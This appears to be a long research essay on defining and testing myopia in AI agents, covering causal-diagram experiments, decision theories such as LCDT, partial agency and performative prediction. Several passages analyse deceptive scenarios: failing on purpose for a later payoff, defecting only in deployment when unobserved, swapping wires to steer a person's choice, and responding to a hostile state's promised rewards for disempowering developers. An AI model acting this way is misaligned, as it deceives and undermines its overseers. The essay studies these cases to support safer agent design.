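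The proof that these algorithms recover the correct diagram needs five assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every intervention on the mechanisms, so they must know about it. They must always break ties between equally good rules in the same way, or a meaningless switch would look like adaptation. Only decisions may have terminal edges into their mechanisms. The experimenter must be able to make each variable any deterministic function of its direct causes. Finally, if we link each decision to whichever of its agent's utilities it can affect, each connected group must contain all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent.

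These conditions are hard to meet, and the procedure also requires many experiments. In the comments on a post by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This estimate accounts for the number of pairs to check, but the published procedure also tries every setting of the other variables for each pair, and the number of settings grows much faster. Everitt replies that the work's main value is conceptual and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist. A test for myopia needs far fewer experiments, because it concerns only a few edges into one decision rule.

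### A test for myopia

The following test is derived from the definition in *Discovering Agents* but does not appear in the paper. The experimenter changes only the mechanism of R2, holding the mechanisms of R1 and S2 and the rule for D2 fixed, and checks whether the rule for D1 changes.

In take-or-invest, we can replace the bonus of 3 with x and let the agent always take at D2. As before, a farsighted agent invests once x exceeds 1/γ. With γ = 0.1, it takes when the bonus is 3 but switches to investing once the bonus exceeds 10. The myopic agent never switches, because the bonus does not affect R1.

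A machine that always takes would also never switch, but like the rock, it is not an agent. So we also need to check that the rule for D1 responds to the mechanism of R1. If investing earned 2 immediately, the myopic agent would invest, but the machine would still take. The table shows what each system does at D1.

| System | x = 0 | x = 3 | x = 12 | x = 0 and investing earns 2 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
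| Farsighted, γ = 0.9 | take | invest | invest | invest |
| Farsighted, γ = 0.1 | take | take | invest | invest |
| Myopic | take | take | take | invest |
| Machine that always takes | take | take | take | take |

For a farsighted agent, the edge from the mechanism of R2 to the rule for D1 is terminal. R2 affects nothing else in the model, and the agent would stop adapting to R2's mechanism if D1 no longer affected R1 or S2. The farsighted agent also adapts to the mechanism of S2. If taking at D1 produced the later bonus and investing did not, the agent would take. The edge from the mechanism of S2 to the rule for D1 is not terminal, because it disappears when S2 no longer affects R2 or D2. The myopic agent's rule for D1 has neither edge.

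Trying larger and larger bonuses can never show that γ is exactly 0. If an agent still takes when x is 100, we can conclude only that its γ is at most 0.01. Making the immediate rewards more alike gives a tighter bound. If taking earns only 0.1 more than investing, a farsighted agent switches once x exceeds 0.1/γ, so an agent that still takes at x = 100 has a γ of at most 0.001. If the immediate rewards are equal, every farsighted agent invests when x is positive and takes when x is negative. But a myopic agent is then indifferent, and the test works only if the agent always breaks the tie in the same way, which a real learner may not do.

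### Agents that act on an estimate

The test helps with the agent whose only utility at D1 is its own estimate of long-run value. That agent invests because it estimates 3.6 for investing and 1.9 for taking. If it had learned with the same γ of 0.9 but no bonus, it would estimate 0.9 for investing and would take instead. Its behaviour therefore adapts to later reward, although its diagram looks myopic.

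But the experimenter must be careful about which variables to fix. Kenton and colleagues model an actor-critic system in which both parts are agents and the actor follows the critic's advice. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the estimate for the chosen action. The critic's rule adapts directly to the mechanism of the state, but the actor's rule does not, because the actor keeps following the critic's advice if that advice stays the same.

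Likewise, in take-or-invest, the agent would continue to invest if the experimenter removed the bonus but fixed the estimates at 1.9 and 3.6. A test that looked only for a direct edge from the mechanism of R2 to the rule for D1 would wrongly classify the agent as myopic.

One solution is to also look for indirect paths, such as the one from the mechanism of R2 through the estimates to the rule for D1. Kenton and colleagues interpret such a path in a recommender system as a sign of goal-directed influence. Another solution is to leave the estimates out of the model. When Kenton and colleagues do this for the actor-critic system, they get a single agent with an instrumental control incentive on the state and the reward. Either way, the test has to cover everything that helps choose the action, including the part that makes the estimates.

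This also limits what we can conclude from utility nodes. Kenton and colleagues warn that a graphical analysis of incentives is unreliable if any mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. Drawing an estimate of long-run value as a utility node creates this problem, because learning adjusts the estimate to the mechanism of R2.

### One agent or two

The farsighted agent in take-or-invest has three terminal edges. The mechanisms of R1 and R2 both have edges to the rule for D1, and the mechanism of R2 also has one to the rule for D2. These edges connect all the decisions and rewards, so the algorithm finds one agent. The myopic agent has only two terminal edges, from R1 to D1 and from R2 to D2. No terminal edge connects the two pairs, so the algorithm finds two agents, even if the same neural network makes both decisions. This division follows from the experiments and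 the grouping assumption, rather than from a modeller's choice to draw a myopic agent as two players.

That assumption is partly a convention. If a system reasons about two decisions independently, Kenton and colleagues see no way to tell by experiment whether one agent or two made them. They assume for simplicity that only separate agents reason about their decisions independently. When the algorithm finds two agents in a myopic system, this means that the system's two decisions serve unconnected goals, even if the system doesn't contain two separate parts.

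The number of agents is also an unreliable sign of myopia. Suppose investing has no later effect, so each decision affects only its own reward. Even a farsighted agent that maximises R1 + R2 would then have separate terminal edges for each step, and the algorithm would split it in two. The split can indicate myopia only if D1 can affect R2.

Agents with intermediate horizons can produce the opposite mistake. In a three-step version where each decision serves the current reward and the next one, the rule for D1 adapts to R1 and R2, the rule for D2 to R2 and R3, and the rule for D3 to R3. These are all connected, so the algorithm finds a single agent that maximises the sum of the three rewards. Such an agent would also adapt its rule for D1 to R3, because D1 can affect R3 through what the agent observes at D2. But the rule for D1 does not adapt to R3.

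Kenton and colleagues find a similar problem when a human and a robot share one utility. They believe the underlying graph of mechanisms is correct, but the algorithm merges the human and the robot into one agent. In the comments on their post, Kenton says he expects a coarser model to preserve whether a system contains any agents, but not how many. For myopia, it is therefore safer to look at the individual edges than to count agents.

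### One rule for both steps

So far each decision has had its own rule, but a trained neural network often uses the same weights at every step. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, represent this by drawing arrows from one decision-rule node to several decisions. They call such an agent absent-minded, after a puzzle about a driver who cannot tell which of two motorway exits he has reached. He gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for staying on the road. He therefore gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he never does. The best shared rule is to exit with probability 1/3 each time, which gets him 4/3 on average and is a compromise between staying on at the first exit and leaving at the second.

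Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same possible actions and observations. Take-or-invest meets this condition if we hide S2 from the agent, so that it observes nothing at either step. Its rule is then to take both times or to invest both times, and randomising does no better here. This restriction alone changes when a farsighted agent switches from taking to investing. By investing at D1, it now also gives up the reward for taking at D2, so it invests only if γx is greater than 1 + γ. With γ = 0.1, the bonus x at which it switches rises from 10 to 11.

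The bigger problem is that the experimenter can no longer fix the rule for D2 while watching the rule for D1, because they are the same variable. This can make a myopic agent look farsighted. Suppose the experimenter changes the mechanism of R2 so that investing at D2 earns 5 immediately. A learner that counts only immediate rewards would get 1 + 1 from taking twice and 0 + 5 from investing twice, leaving aside the bonus from the first step. It switches to investing at both decisions, so the rule for D1 responds to the mechanism of R2 even though the learner gives no weight to later rewards.

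The experimenter could try to avoid this by changing only the bonus x. Whether that works depends on how the learner chooses its rule. If it compares the two actions at each step given the same past, taking always earns 1 more, so it takes regardless of x. If it instead compares whole rules by the reward they produce at the second step, taking both times gives an R2 of 1 and investing both times gives an R2 of x, so it invests when x is 3. It counts only that step's reward, but the rule it is evaluating also applied at D1, where investing produced the bonus. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use their own decision rules to influence their utility in such ways.

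A shared rule also changes the number of agents. The single rule adapts to both R1 and R2, so grouping by terminal edges gives one agent whether it is myopic or farsighted. The definitions in *Discovering Agents* exclude this case because they require a separate mechanism for each variable. Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, encounters the problem while modelling converged learning systems, including one that chooses each action for the reward of that step. He considers drawing two of its steps as two agents with a shared rule, but finds this unnatural because the system essentially contains one agent. He instead treats the rule at one step as the decision rule and the rule at the other as a variable that must have the same value. This gives one agent, but it treats one of two equivalent decisions as part of the environment.

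### Frozen policies

Many trained systems stop learning before anyone uses them. If the bonus then rises to 12, a network with fixed weights and no information about the change will keep acting as before, whether or not its training counted later rewards. A test on the network alone would therefore show no adaptation in either case.

Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition and compare such a network to a thermostat. An installed thermostat will not adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat is an agent only when we include the process that created it. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. To test for myopia, an experimenter would have to retrain the system with different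 bonuses and compare the resulting rules.

This is reasonable for a designer who wants to know what a training method selects for. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know about a particular network. Suppose that farsighted training with no bonus and myopic training with a bonus of 3 happen to produce identical networks that always take. The test would classify the first training process as farsighted and the second as myopic. The networks would behave identically in every situation, so on this view they differ only in how they were trained.

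In the comments on the post by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt suggests a distinction that might help, between systems that merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training and "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt describes his thoughts on this as half-developed. If a trained system can adapt when it learns about a new bonus, an experimenter can test it without retraining it.

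### What counts as a mechanism

Suppose such a system reads that the bonus is now 12 and switches from taking to investing. We could say that its decision rule has changed, or that it always had the rule of investing when the stated bonus was high enough and only its observation has changed. Ånestrand notices the same ambiguity in people. If we treat a person's memory as an object-level variable, their policy for using it may change very slowly, even as they learn a great deal. For the myopia test, we can check whether the action at D1 depends on the bonus, however we describe the change.

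Carey raises the broader problem in a comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues. The definition works once we have divided the variables into mechanisms and object-level variables, but a physical system is not already divided this way. He asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. He thinks the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a way to identify them. Everitt replies that a repeated game gives a natural division, since we can start from the object-level variables of each round and derive the mechanisms from how behaviour depends on earlier rounds. He adds that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution.

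Everitt's reply is convincing when the rounds are separate, but for myopia the length of a round matters. If a round is the whole two-step task, it contains D1, S2 and R2, and we can ask whether the agent adapts to the delayed bonus. If a round is a single step, it contains only one decision and one reward, so the model leaves out the effect of investing. The modeller therefore has to anticipate which later effects might matter.

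The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. According to Kenton and colleagues, if a model leaves out a utility, the algorithm labels that utility's direct causes as utilities instead. If we leave R2 out of take-or-invest, the algorithm labels S2 as a utility of the farsighted agent at D1, because that agent still adapts to how D1 affects S2. The myopic agent does not, so the test can still distinguish the two agents unless the model leaves out S2 as well.

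*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses ordinary causal models, so it doesn't need to separate mechanisms from object-level variables. It measures how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, which gives a continuous scale instead of a binary answer. This seems better suited to agents that differ only in how much they discount. But a measurement made in one set of circumstances may not hold in others. When the bonus is 3, a myopic agent and an agent with γ = 0.1 both take at every step, so no measure of that behaviour alone can distinguish them. Applying the measure under interventions might distinguish them, but the paper leaves that for future work.

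### When the agent does not respond

Even a well-designed test can't show why an agent failed to respond. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes this difficulty explicit by adopting a version of Kenton and colleagues' definition in which the system would adapt if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. A farsighted agent with γ = 0.9 that knows the immediate rewards but not the bonus would make the same choices as the myopic agent in every column of the table.

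Retraining may not remove this ignorance. If a learner settles on taking before it has tried investing often enough, it may never discover the bonus. It may also see the higher reward at the next step without connecting it to the earlier investment.

To check whether the agent knows about the bonus, the experimenter could offer it an immediate reward, before it acts at D1, for correctly predicting R2 after each action. With a bonus of 12, R2 is 1 if the agent takes twice and 13 if it invests and then takes. If the agent predicts both values correctly and still takes at D1, it is not simply ignorant of the bonus. If it predicts them wrongly, we still don't know whether it would care about the bonus if it knew about it.

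But an agent that can make these predictions may not use them when it chooses. It could give later rewards no weight, or give them full weight but choose as though D1 had no effect on them. In both cases it would take at D1 regardless of the bonus, so we could not tell which kind of agent it was by changing the mechanism of R2.

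## The view that myopia lies in the agent's reasoning

An agent that values only its present reward still has to work out how that reward depends on its choice. Depending on how it reasons, it may give up present reward in a way that benefits other time steps, even though it doesn't value reward at those steps. Some researchers therefore look for myopia in an agent's decision theory, the rule it uses to choose an action based on its beliefs and goals.

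In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Xu and Hubinger argue for this view with an example in which an agent can press a button at each step. Pressing adds 1 to the reward for that step and subtracts 10 from the reward for the next. They want agents that reliably press the button, because an agent that refrains resembles a deceptive one in giving up reward now for more reward later.

### Agents that choose alike

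The agent at each step loses 10 if its predecessor pressed, which has probability q. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10q and refraining −10q, so pressing is better by 1 whatever q is. An agent reasons this way under causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an action only by what it causes. The predecessor has already chosen, so nothing the agent does can change q.

But the agent may know that its predecessor faced the same choice and reasoned in much the same way. If the agent presses, it can expect that its predecessor pressed too, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it can expect that its predecessor refrained, for a total of 0. Refraining therefore looks better by 9, even to an agent that cares only about its own reward. Xu and Hubinger call this kind of reasoning superrationality.

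The two agents need not be exact copies. Suppose the agent thinks its predecessor pressed with probability a if it presses itself, and with probability b if it refrains. It refrains when −10b > 1 − 10a, that is, when a − b > 0.1. In a long version of take-or-invest, investing lowers the agent's current reward by 1 and an earlier investment raises it by 3, so a myopic agent that reasons this way invests if doing so adds more than 1/3 to the probability it assigns to its predecessor having invested. A farsighted agent likewise invests only if γ exceeds 1/3. Similarity between steps can therefore have the same effect on behaviour as a discount factor above 0.

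The argument requires that the agent cannot see what its predecessor did. In two-step take-or-invest, the agent at D2 sees S2, so it learns nothing more about the past from its own choice, and it takes. The agent at D1 has no predecessor, so it takes as well. An agent that sees S2 may still invest under updateless or functional decision theory, which evaluate an agent's general way of choosing instead of the single act. Xu and Hubinger expect agents of both kinds to accept bargains between time steps.

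### Uncertainty about the time step

An agent can also decline to press without any thought of agents like itself. Suppose that pressing still earns 1 now but takes 10 from every agent at a step later than 1,000, including the one that presses if it is at such a step. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses, whatever this costs the later ones. An agent that doesn't know its step has to allow for the chance p that it is one of those who pay. Pressing changes its expected reward by

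1 − 10p.

Pressing gains 0.5 at p = 0.05 and loses 1 at p = 0.2. The agent refrains from pressing once p exceeds 0.1. If it thinks it is equally likely to be at any step of a task with N steps, then p is (N − 1000)/N, and it refrains when the task has 1,112 steps or more. CDT gives the same answer, because the agent's action would cause the possible loss to its own reward.

Xu and Hubinger give another example based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator −1. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the players' actions are swapped before the payoffs are worked out, each player expects (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, since it yields 1 rather than 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 rather than −1 against a defector.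 Xu and Hubinger compare the effect to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. For a trained model, the corresponding uncertainty is whether it is in training or in use.

A more recent version of this worry concerns AI systems that seek reward. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (Redwood Research, 2026) considers a hostile state that promises to reward a model later, or to simulate it, depending on whether the model helped to disempower its developers. The author thinks it worryingly likely that reward-seeking systems would respond to such promises, and considers the available countermeasures somewhat unreliable.

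Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent using it would defect against copies of itself, break any bargain with other time steps, never doubt which time step it was at, and never turn itself into an agent that reasons differently. Causal decision theory (CDT) meets the first two requirements and perhaps the third. It fails the last because agents with other decision theories do better on many of these problems, which gives a CDT agent a reason to replace its own.

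### Deciding as if other agents were out of reach

Shimi and Hubinger, in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), modify CDT with deception in mind. LCDT stands for lonely causal decision theory. An agent that uses it decides as if its action could not influence any other agent's decision, including the decisions it will make itself later on. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from the causal diagram that represents the agent's beliefs, with every decision marked as such, whether it belongs to this agent, another machine or a person.
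2. Find every directed path from the present decision to another decision, and cut the last arrow on it, the one that enters the other decision.
3. Give each decision that has lost an arrow a fixed probability distribution, by averaging over what the agent previously expected itself to do.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in the altered diagram, then carry it out in the real world.

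Suppose a person will open a door with probability 0.9 if the agent asks and 0.1 if it does not, and the agent had thought itself equally likely to ask or not. After the cut, the agent calculates that the person will open the door with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whether or not it asks, so asking seems pointless. Shimi and Hubinger accept this as a real loss of ability. The cut applies only while the agent is deciding, so at other times it can learn and keep an accurate model in which asking makes the person more likely to open the door.

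One of their test problems gives an agent a reason to fail on purpose. Over n rounds, the agent's task is to choose the same action as a human. In every round but the last, it knows what the human will do and gets 1 for a match. In the last round, a match is worth 2n. If the agent has failed in every earlier round, the human copies its final action, so a match is certain. Otherwise, the human chooses at random.

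With five rounds, an agent that matches the human four times gets 4 plus a half chance of 10, an expected total of 9. An agent that fails four times on purpose is certain to get 10. A CDT agent that counts all five rewards therefore fails on purpose. In the diagram, its first decision has arrows to the first reward, to its own later decisions and to the human's last decision. An LCDT agent cuts all of these except the arrow to the first reward. Matching then appears to gain 1 and lose nothing, so the agent matches, and it does the same in the next three rounds. It still counts the final 10 in full but does not believe that failing now would help it get that reward.

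In another test, the agent cannot tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches, or in deployment. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the task, defecting in deployment earns 4, and cooperating throughout earns nothing. With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d expects d + 4d(1 − d), which is highest at d = 5/8. (Shimi and Hubinger give 1/3, which is the answer to the driver's puzzle on which they base the test, but that puzzle has different payoffs.) The LCDT agent's reward in training depends on the overseer's decision, which the agent thinks it cannot affect, so it considers only the reward in deployment. It therefore always defects, including in training, where the overseer sees it.

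### Cutting beliefs and removing utilities

Removing R2 from the utility nodes, as in the first view of myopia, leaves the agent's beliefs alone and changes what it wants. LCDT leaves its wants alone and changes its beliefs. In take-or-invest the two have different results:

| Effect of D1 | R2 is not a utility | LCDT, with R1 and R2 as utilities |
|---|---|---|
| on R1 | counts | counts |
| on R2 through S2 alone | known, but has no value | counts |
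| on D2 through S2 | known, but has no value | cut |
| on R2 through S2 and then D2 | known, but has no value | cut |

The LCDT agent still invests. It cuts only the information arrow from S2 to D2, and the bonus reaches R2 without passing through D2. If the agent expects to take at D2 with probability q, investing at D1 is worth γ(3 + q) and taking is worth 1 + γq. It invests when γ exceeds 1/3, just as it would without the cut. LCDT alone therefore does not make an agent myopic in the sense of caring only about the present reward. One commenter on the post by Shimi and Hubinger objected to the word "myopia" for this reason. An author suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia", but the commenter still found these terms misleading.

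LCDT can also make an agent ignore an effect within a single step. Suppose a human operator watched D1 and then decided whether to pay R1. The myopic agent would take in order to earn the payment. The LCDT agent would think it couldn't influence the operator's decision, so it would expect investing to raise R2 without lowering R1. It would therefore invest at any γ above 0.

When a plan needs the agent's later cooperation, the agent's choice depends on what it expects itself to do later. Suppose the bonus no longer arrives automatically. At D2 the agent can either take, which is worth 1, or collect, which is worth 4 if it invested and 0 if it did not. Let r be the fixed probability of collecting that the LCDT agent assigns to D2 after the cut. Without discounting, investing is worth 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r, and taking is worth 1 + (1 − r) = 2 − r, so the agent invests if r is above 1/4. But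 the agent will in fact collect exactly when it has invested, so r is the probability it gave to investing. The agent therefore does whichever it expected to do.

Shimi and Hubinger recognise this possibility and give the example of an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to carry on. They say that ruling out such plans would require knowing which prior expectations lead to them. In the comments, Shimi adds that he doesn't know how to decide where those expectations should come from.

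### Partial agency

Abram Demski looks for a more general idea behind such cases in *Partial Agency* (2019). A partial agent optimises some of the effects of its outputs and ignores others that also matter for its goal. He compares such an agent to a player in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Each player chooses the best strategy given what the others do, without considering that the others may know its strategy and have adapted to it.

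The button problem shows the difference. Let x be the probability that the agent presses and y the probability that its predecessor pressed, so that its expected reward is

f(x, y) = x − 10y.

A partial agent raises x while treating y as fixed, and settles on x = 1. If its predecessor follows the same strategy, y is also 1 and the agent gets −9. A full agent takes into account that y equals x, so it maximises f(x, x) = −9x and never presses. In machine learning, programmers can similarly block one route of influence with a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes training treat a quantity as constant even though it depends on the parameters being trained.

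Demski does not regard partial agency as a defect. A system that predicts the world could reduce its errors by improving its predictions or by making the world more predictable, and we usually want it to do only the first. He also counts an agent that respects its off switch as partial. He considers CDT more partial than evidential decision theory, under which an agent also takes into account what its action would be evidence for. On this account, leaving out R2 and cutting the arrow into D2 both make an agent partial, but they block different routes.

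A myopic agent is not necessarily partial in the way its designers want. In the comments on Demski's post, Wei Dai describes a predictor that considers only its present answer but finds an output that lets it overwrite the computer's record of its error. It thereby changes the world to fit its prediction within a single step. Demski agrees that this is possible and concludes that myopia may be a weaker condition than partial agency. He also wonders what would keep an agent partial when a full agent could do better by the same standard. He tentatively answers that learning favours partial agency by default, which is a claim about training. He suspects that the concept of partial agency is itself confused, so it is better used to compare proposals than to define myopia.

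### False beliefs about influence

LCDT can give an agent contradictory beliefs. In the comments on the post by Shimi and Hubinger, Joe Collman imagines a person flying a kite that the agent could burn. Burning it changes what the person can do next, but the agent must treat the person's decision as unaffected. The agent could then be almost certain that the kite no longer exists and still expect the person to keep flying it. Koen Holtman replies that the altered model will always produce some score for burning the kite, perhaps by predicting that the person mimes holding the string. He worries that the score may be a poor guide to action.

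Hubinger accepts the contradiction but argues that it arises only at the moment of decision, so it doesn't damage what the agent learns. Collman replies that the agent would still accept any amount of harm that reached people through their decisions, in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might even delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its later decisions will be the same either way. Hubinger answers that LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent that would misbehave in deployment also misbehaves in training, where its developers can see the problem and correct it. It is not meant to make the agent good. This answer assumes that training includes situations that bring out the misbehavior and that the developers notice it.

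Collman also gives an example in which people might not notice what the agent has done. Suppose a person chooses between buttons A and B, and the agent wants the result of A but expects the person to press B nine times in ten. The agent assumes it can't influence the choice, but it can swap the wires, which raises the chance of the result it wants from 0.1 to 0.9. LCDT permits this because the path from the agent's action to the wires doesn't pass through anyone's decision. One of LCDT's proposers replies that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap. Collman agrees that it wouldn't try to hide the swap, but points out that it would have no reason to reveal it either. If developers train away every case they catch, the remaining cases will be the ones they missed. This seems the most serious objection, because people could be misled even when the agent applies LCDT perfectly.

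### What counts as an agent

LCDT's protection depends on which nodes the agent's model marks as decisions. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that LCDT provides no protection if the model represents a person as many small mechanisms, none of which is an agent. A commenter imagines such a system reasoning that it can never influence an agent, but that it has found inputs to certain biological neural networks that produce useful results.

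One of the authors answers that a correct implementation would have to recognise the person as an agent at every level of description, and that marking too many things as agents would be safe. One suggestion in the post is to train the system to imitate how people attribute intentions, since people tend to see agents where there are none. Marking too many things has a drawback, though, because if the model marked the sensor that measures reward as an agent, the system would think it could not affect its own reward. Holtman makes the more modest claim that even imperfect marking would suppress some forms of manipulation.

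The experiments that Kenton and colleagues propose for discovering agents could in principle identify which parts of an LCDT system's causal model are agents. But these experiments generally classify the training process as the agent, not the fixed network it produces. LCDT might therefore not prevent a system that relied on their definition of an agent from manipulating another AI system whose training had ended.

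### Changing its own reasoning

A CDT agent changes its own decision procedure whenever it expects to gain by doing so. An LCDT agent expects no such gain, because it believes its present action cannot affect its later decisions. Shimi and Hubinger expect it to leave its decision procedure unchanged, since that takes the least effort.

Some commenters doubt that this would last. One argues that an agent able to build a causal model of the world should be able to work out that the missing arrows belong there. Hubinger replies that the agent does know about those effects but doesn't act on them. To show that the agent would abandon LCDT, a critic would have to find a situation in which LCDT itself recommends the change. Shimi adds that the agent decides from the altered diagram alone, which doesn't contain the knowledge needed to restore the arrows.

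That reply addresses deliberate changes but not accidental ones. Under LCDT, an agent that sees no benefit in altering its later reasoning also sees no harm in it, so it has no reason to preserve that reasoning. It could therefore damage its decision procedure while pursuing some other gain, as in the case of the freed disk space.

The same indifference makes it hard for the agent to think a problem through. Gathering background knowledge helps only through later decisions. If the agent expects to do nothing after the present moment, it has no reason to gather any, but if it expects to go on reasoning as it does now, long-term plans become possible again. Shimi grants that this concern is fair for an agent that has to solve problems directly. He and Hubinger would instead use LCDT agents as simulators, which output whatever some trusted system would do. The system they prefer to simulate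 is an imagined hierarchy of people who answer questions with the help of simulated people. The agent only needs to match its output to theirs, which does not require influencing them.

Collman doubts that an LCDT agent could run such a simulation well. An accurate simulation of people would probably contain parts that count as agents, and the LCDT agent would think it had no influence on anything that depended on those parts' decisions, so it would misjudge the effect of any adjustment it made to the simulation. Hubinger calls this a real concern. He hopes the LCDT agent could simulate people by methods that involve no agents, which he thinks would be safer, but he allows that there may be no efficient way to do it.

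## Whether learning from immediate reward settles on a myopic policy

The designer of a neural network chooses a learning algorithm and the reward it learns from, but cannot simply write a decision theory into the network. Some algorithms may produce a non-myopic agent even with a discount factor of 0, when they score each action by the reward of the same step. The agent's earlier actions helped to create the situations in which it now earns reward, and these algorithms can learn this connection.

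### A model of finished learning

The causal models discussed so far contain decision rules but do not show how an agent learns them. Ånestrand starts from a model that does, with a copy of every variable, including the decision rule, for each time step. Arrows that he calls update edges run from what happens at one step to the decision rule at the next.

His simplest example is a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how much reward each one gives. At each step, the old decision rule, the chosen option and the reward determine the new decision rule. No arrow runs directly to the decision rule from the reward's mechanism, which determines how much reward each option gives, so the agent learns about that mechanism only through the rewards it receives.

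A temporally abstracted model (TAM) replaces this sequence with a model of the system after learning has converged. For the bandit, it contains one choice and one reward. An arrow now runs from the reward's mechanism to the decision rule, because the agent would have settled on a different rule if the rewards had been different. This arrow represents the effect of many learning steps.

A system may be able to settle in several ways, and the model's stationarity relations determine which are possible. They require that further learning would not change the decision rule, and that each variable keeps the same probabilities and the same dependence on its causes from one step to the next. The model starts at some late step T and omits everything before it. If this would lose a correlation that the past had created between variables at T, Ånestrand adds an unobserved common cause to restore it.

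Suppose that take-or-invest repeats indefinitely and the agent cannot see whether it invested on the previous step. Let q be the probability that it invests now, and s the probability that it invested on the previous step. These probabilities can stay constant only if s = q. A learning rule that makes an action more likely when it earns more reward on the same step can settle at q = 0, where the agent always takes.

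Some learners could also converge to q = 1, so convergence alone does not guarantee myopia. The algorithm in Ånestrand's main example stops updating a probability once it reaches 0 or 1. An agent that reached q = 1 by chance under such an algorithm would invest forever, because it would never try taking again. Ånestrand considers it unlikely that his learner will get stuck on a bad rule, and assumes for simplicity that it finds the best one.

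A settled model can cover any number of steps. Ånestrand points out that if the agent optimises only for what happens up to a certain step, we can cut the model off there and still represent everything we need to reason about the agent. He calls the result a finite TAM. For a fully myopic agent, one step is enough. But he adds that an agent may instead learn to discount later outcomes, in which case a model with many steps will be accurate.

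We must already know how far ahead the agent looks to decide where to cut the model off, so using a finite TAM means assuming myopia and cannot establish it. In his main example, Ånestrand infers the agent's horizon from the update rule, which makes an action more likely if the reward on the same step was 1 and less likely if it was 0.

A system can also converge without being an agent. If an update rule pushed a system towards taking regardless of the rewards, the system would have a TAM, but Ånestrand would not call its action a decision. He also leaves open how to tell whether a given learner will converge.

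### Best response and long-run optimum

In the bandit, an action affects only its own reward, so the best rule for a single step is also the best in the long run. In take-or-invest, the two differ. The agent earns 1 if it takes and another 3 if it invested on the previous step, so its expected reward per step is

r(q, s) = 1 − q + 3s.

Demski's distinction between partial and full agents also applies to learners. If a learner treats s as fixed, its best response is q = 0, but s then falls to 0 as well, so it ends up earning 1 per step. If it accounts for s following q, it maximises r(q, q) = 1 + 2q, so it chooses q = 1 and earns 3 per step.

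We can also express the difference as the slope of the reward with respect to q, which is −1 if s stays fixed and −1 + 3 = 2 if s changes with q. An algorithm that detects only the direct effect learns to take, and one that also detects the effect through s learns to invest. Both algorithms use the same undiscounted single-step reward.

Ånestrand's main example contains this conflict too, although he does not discuss it. The example has a state, an action and a reward, each of which is 0 or 1. For one choice of parameters, the state always equals the previous action. The chance of a reward is then half the chance that the previous step brought a reward, plus 0.3 if the action differs from the state or 0.2 if they match.

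The best response is to choose action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, so the agent alternates between the states. Its chance of reward is 0.3 in state 0 and 0.3 + 0.3/2 = 0.45 in state 1, an average of 0.375. If it always chose action 1, it would stay in state 1 and its chance of reward would settle at 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4. Ånestrand's stationarity relation for the decision rule selects the alternating agent, because the relation maximises the reward at step T while holding the distribution of states fixed.

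### Stable and optimal predictions

The same distinction arises for forecasts that change what they forecast. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. They call a model θ* performatively stable if θ = θ* minimises

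E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ*),

and performatively optimal if it minimises

E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ).

We check whether θ* is stable by comparing models on the data that θ* produced, but we find the optimal model by judging each model on the data it would produce itself.

One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a simple version, forecasting heads with probability p makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.2p, and the loss is the squared error. The stable forecast is 0.75, because it makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. Its expected loss is 0.1875. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 0.83, which raises the true probability only to about 0.77. That forecast is wrong, but it makes the coin more predictable, and the expected loss falls to 0.1833.

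In take-or-invest, q corresponds to θ, and the loss is the negative of the reward. Always taking is stable, and always investing is optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality cannot be refuted by the data it induces. The agent that always takes fits this description because it never receives a bonus and so has no evidence from its experience that it should invest.

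A common response to changing data is to retrain the model on the data its last version produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this leads to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it always curves upwards by at least some fixed amount) and the model influences the data only weakly. A strongly convex loss also keeps stable and optimal models close together, if neither the loss nor the data changes too abruptly. This guarantee doesn't cover take-or-invest, because its reward is a straight line in q. Its stable and optimal policies lie at opposite ends of the range.

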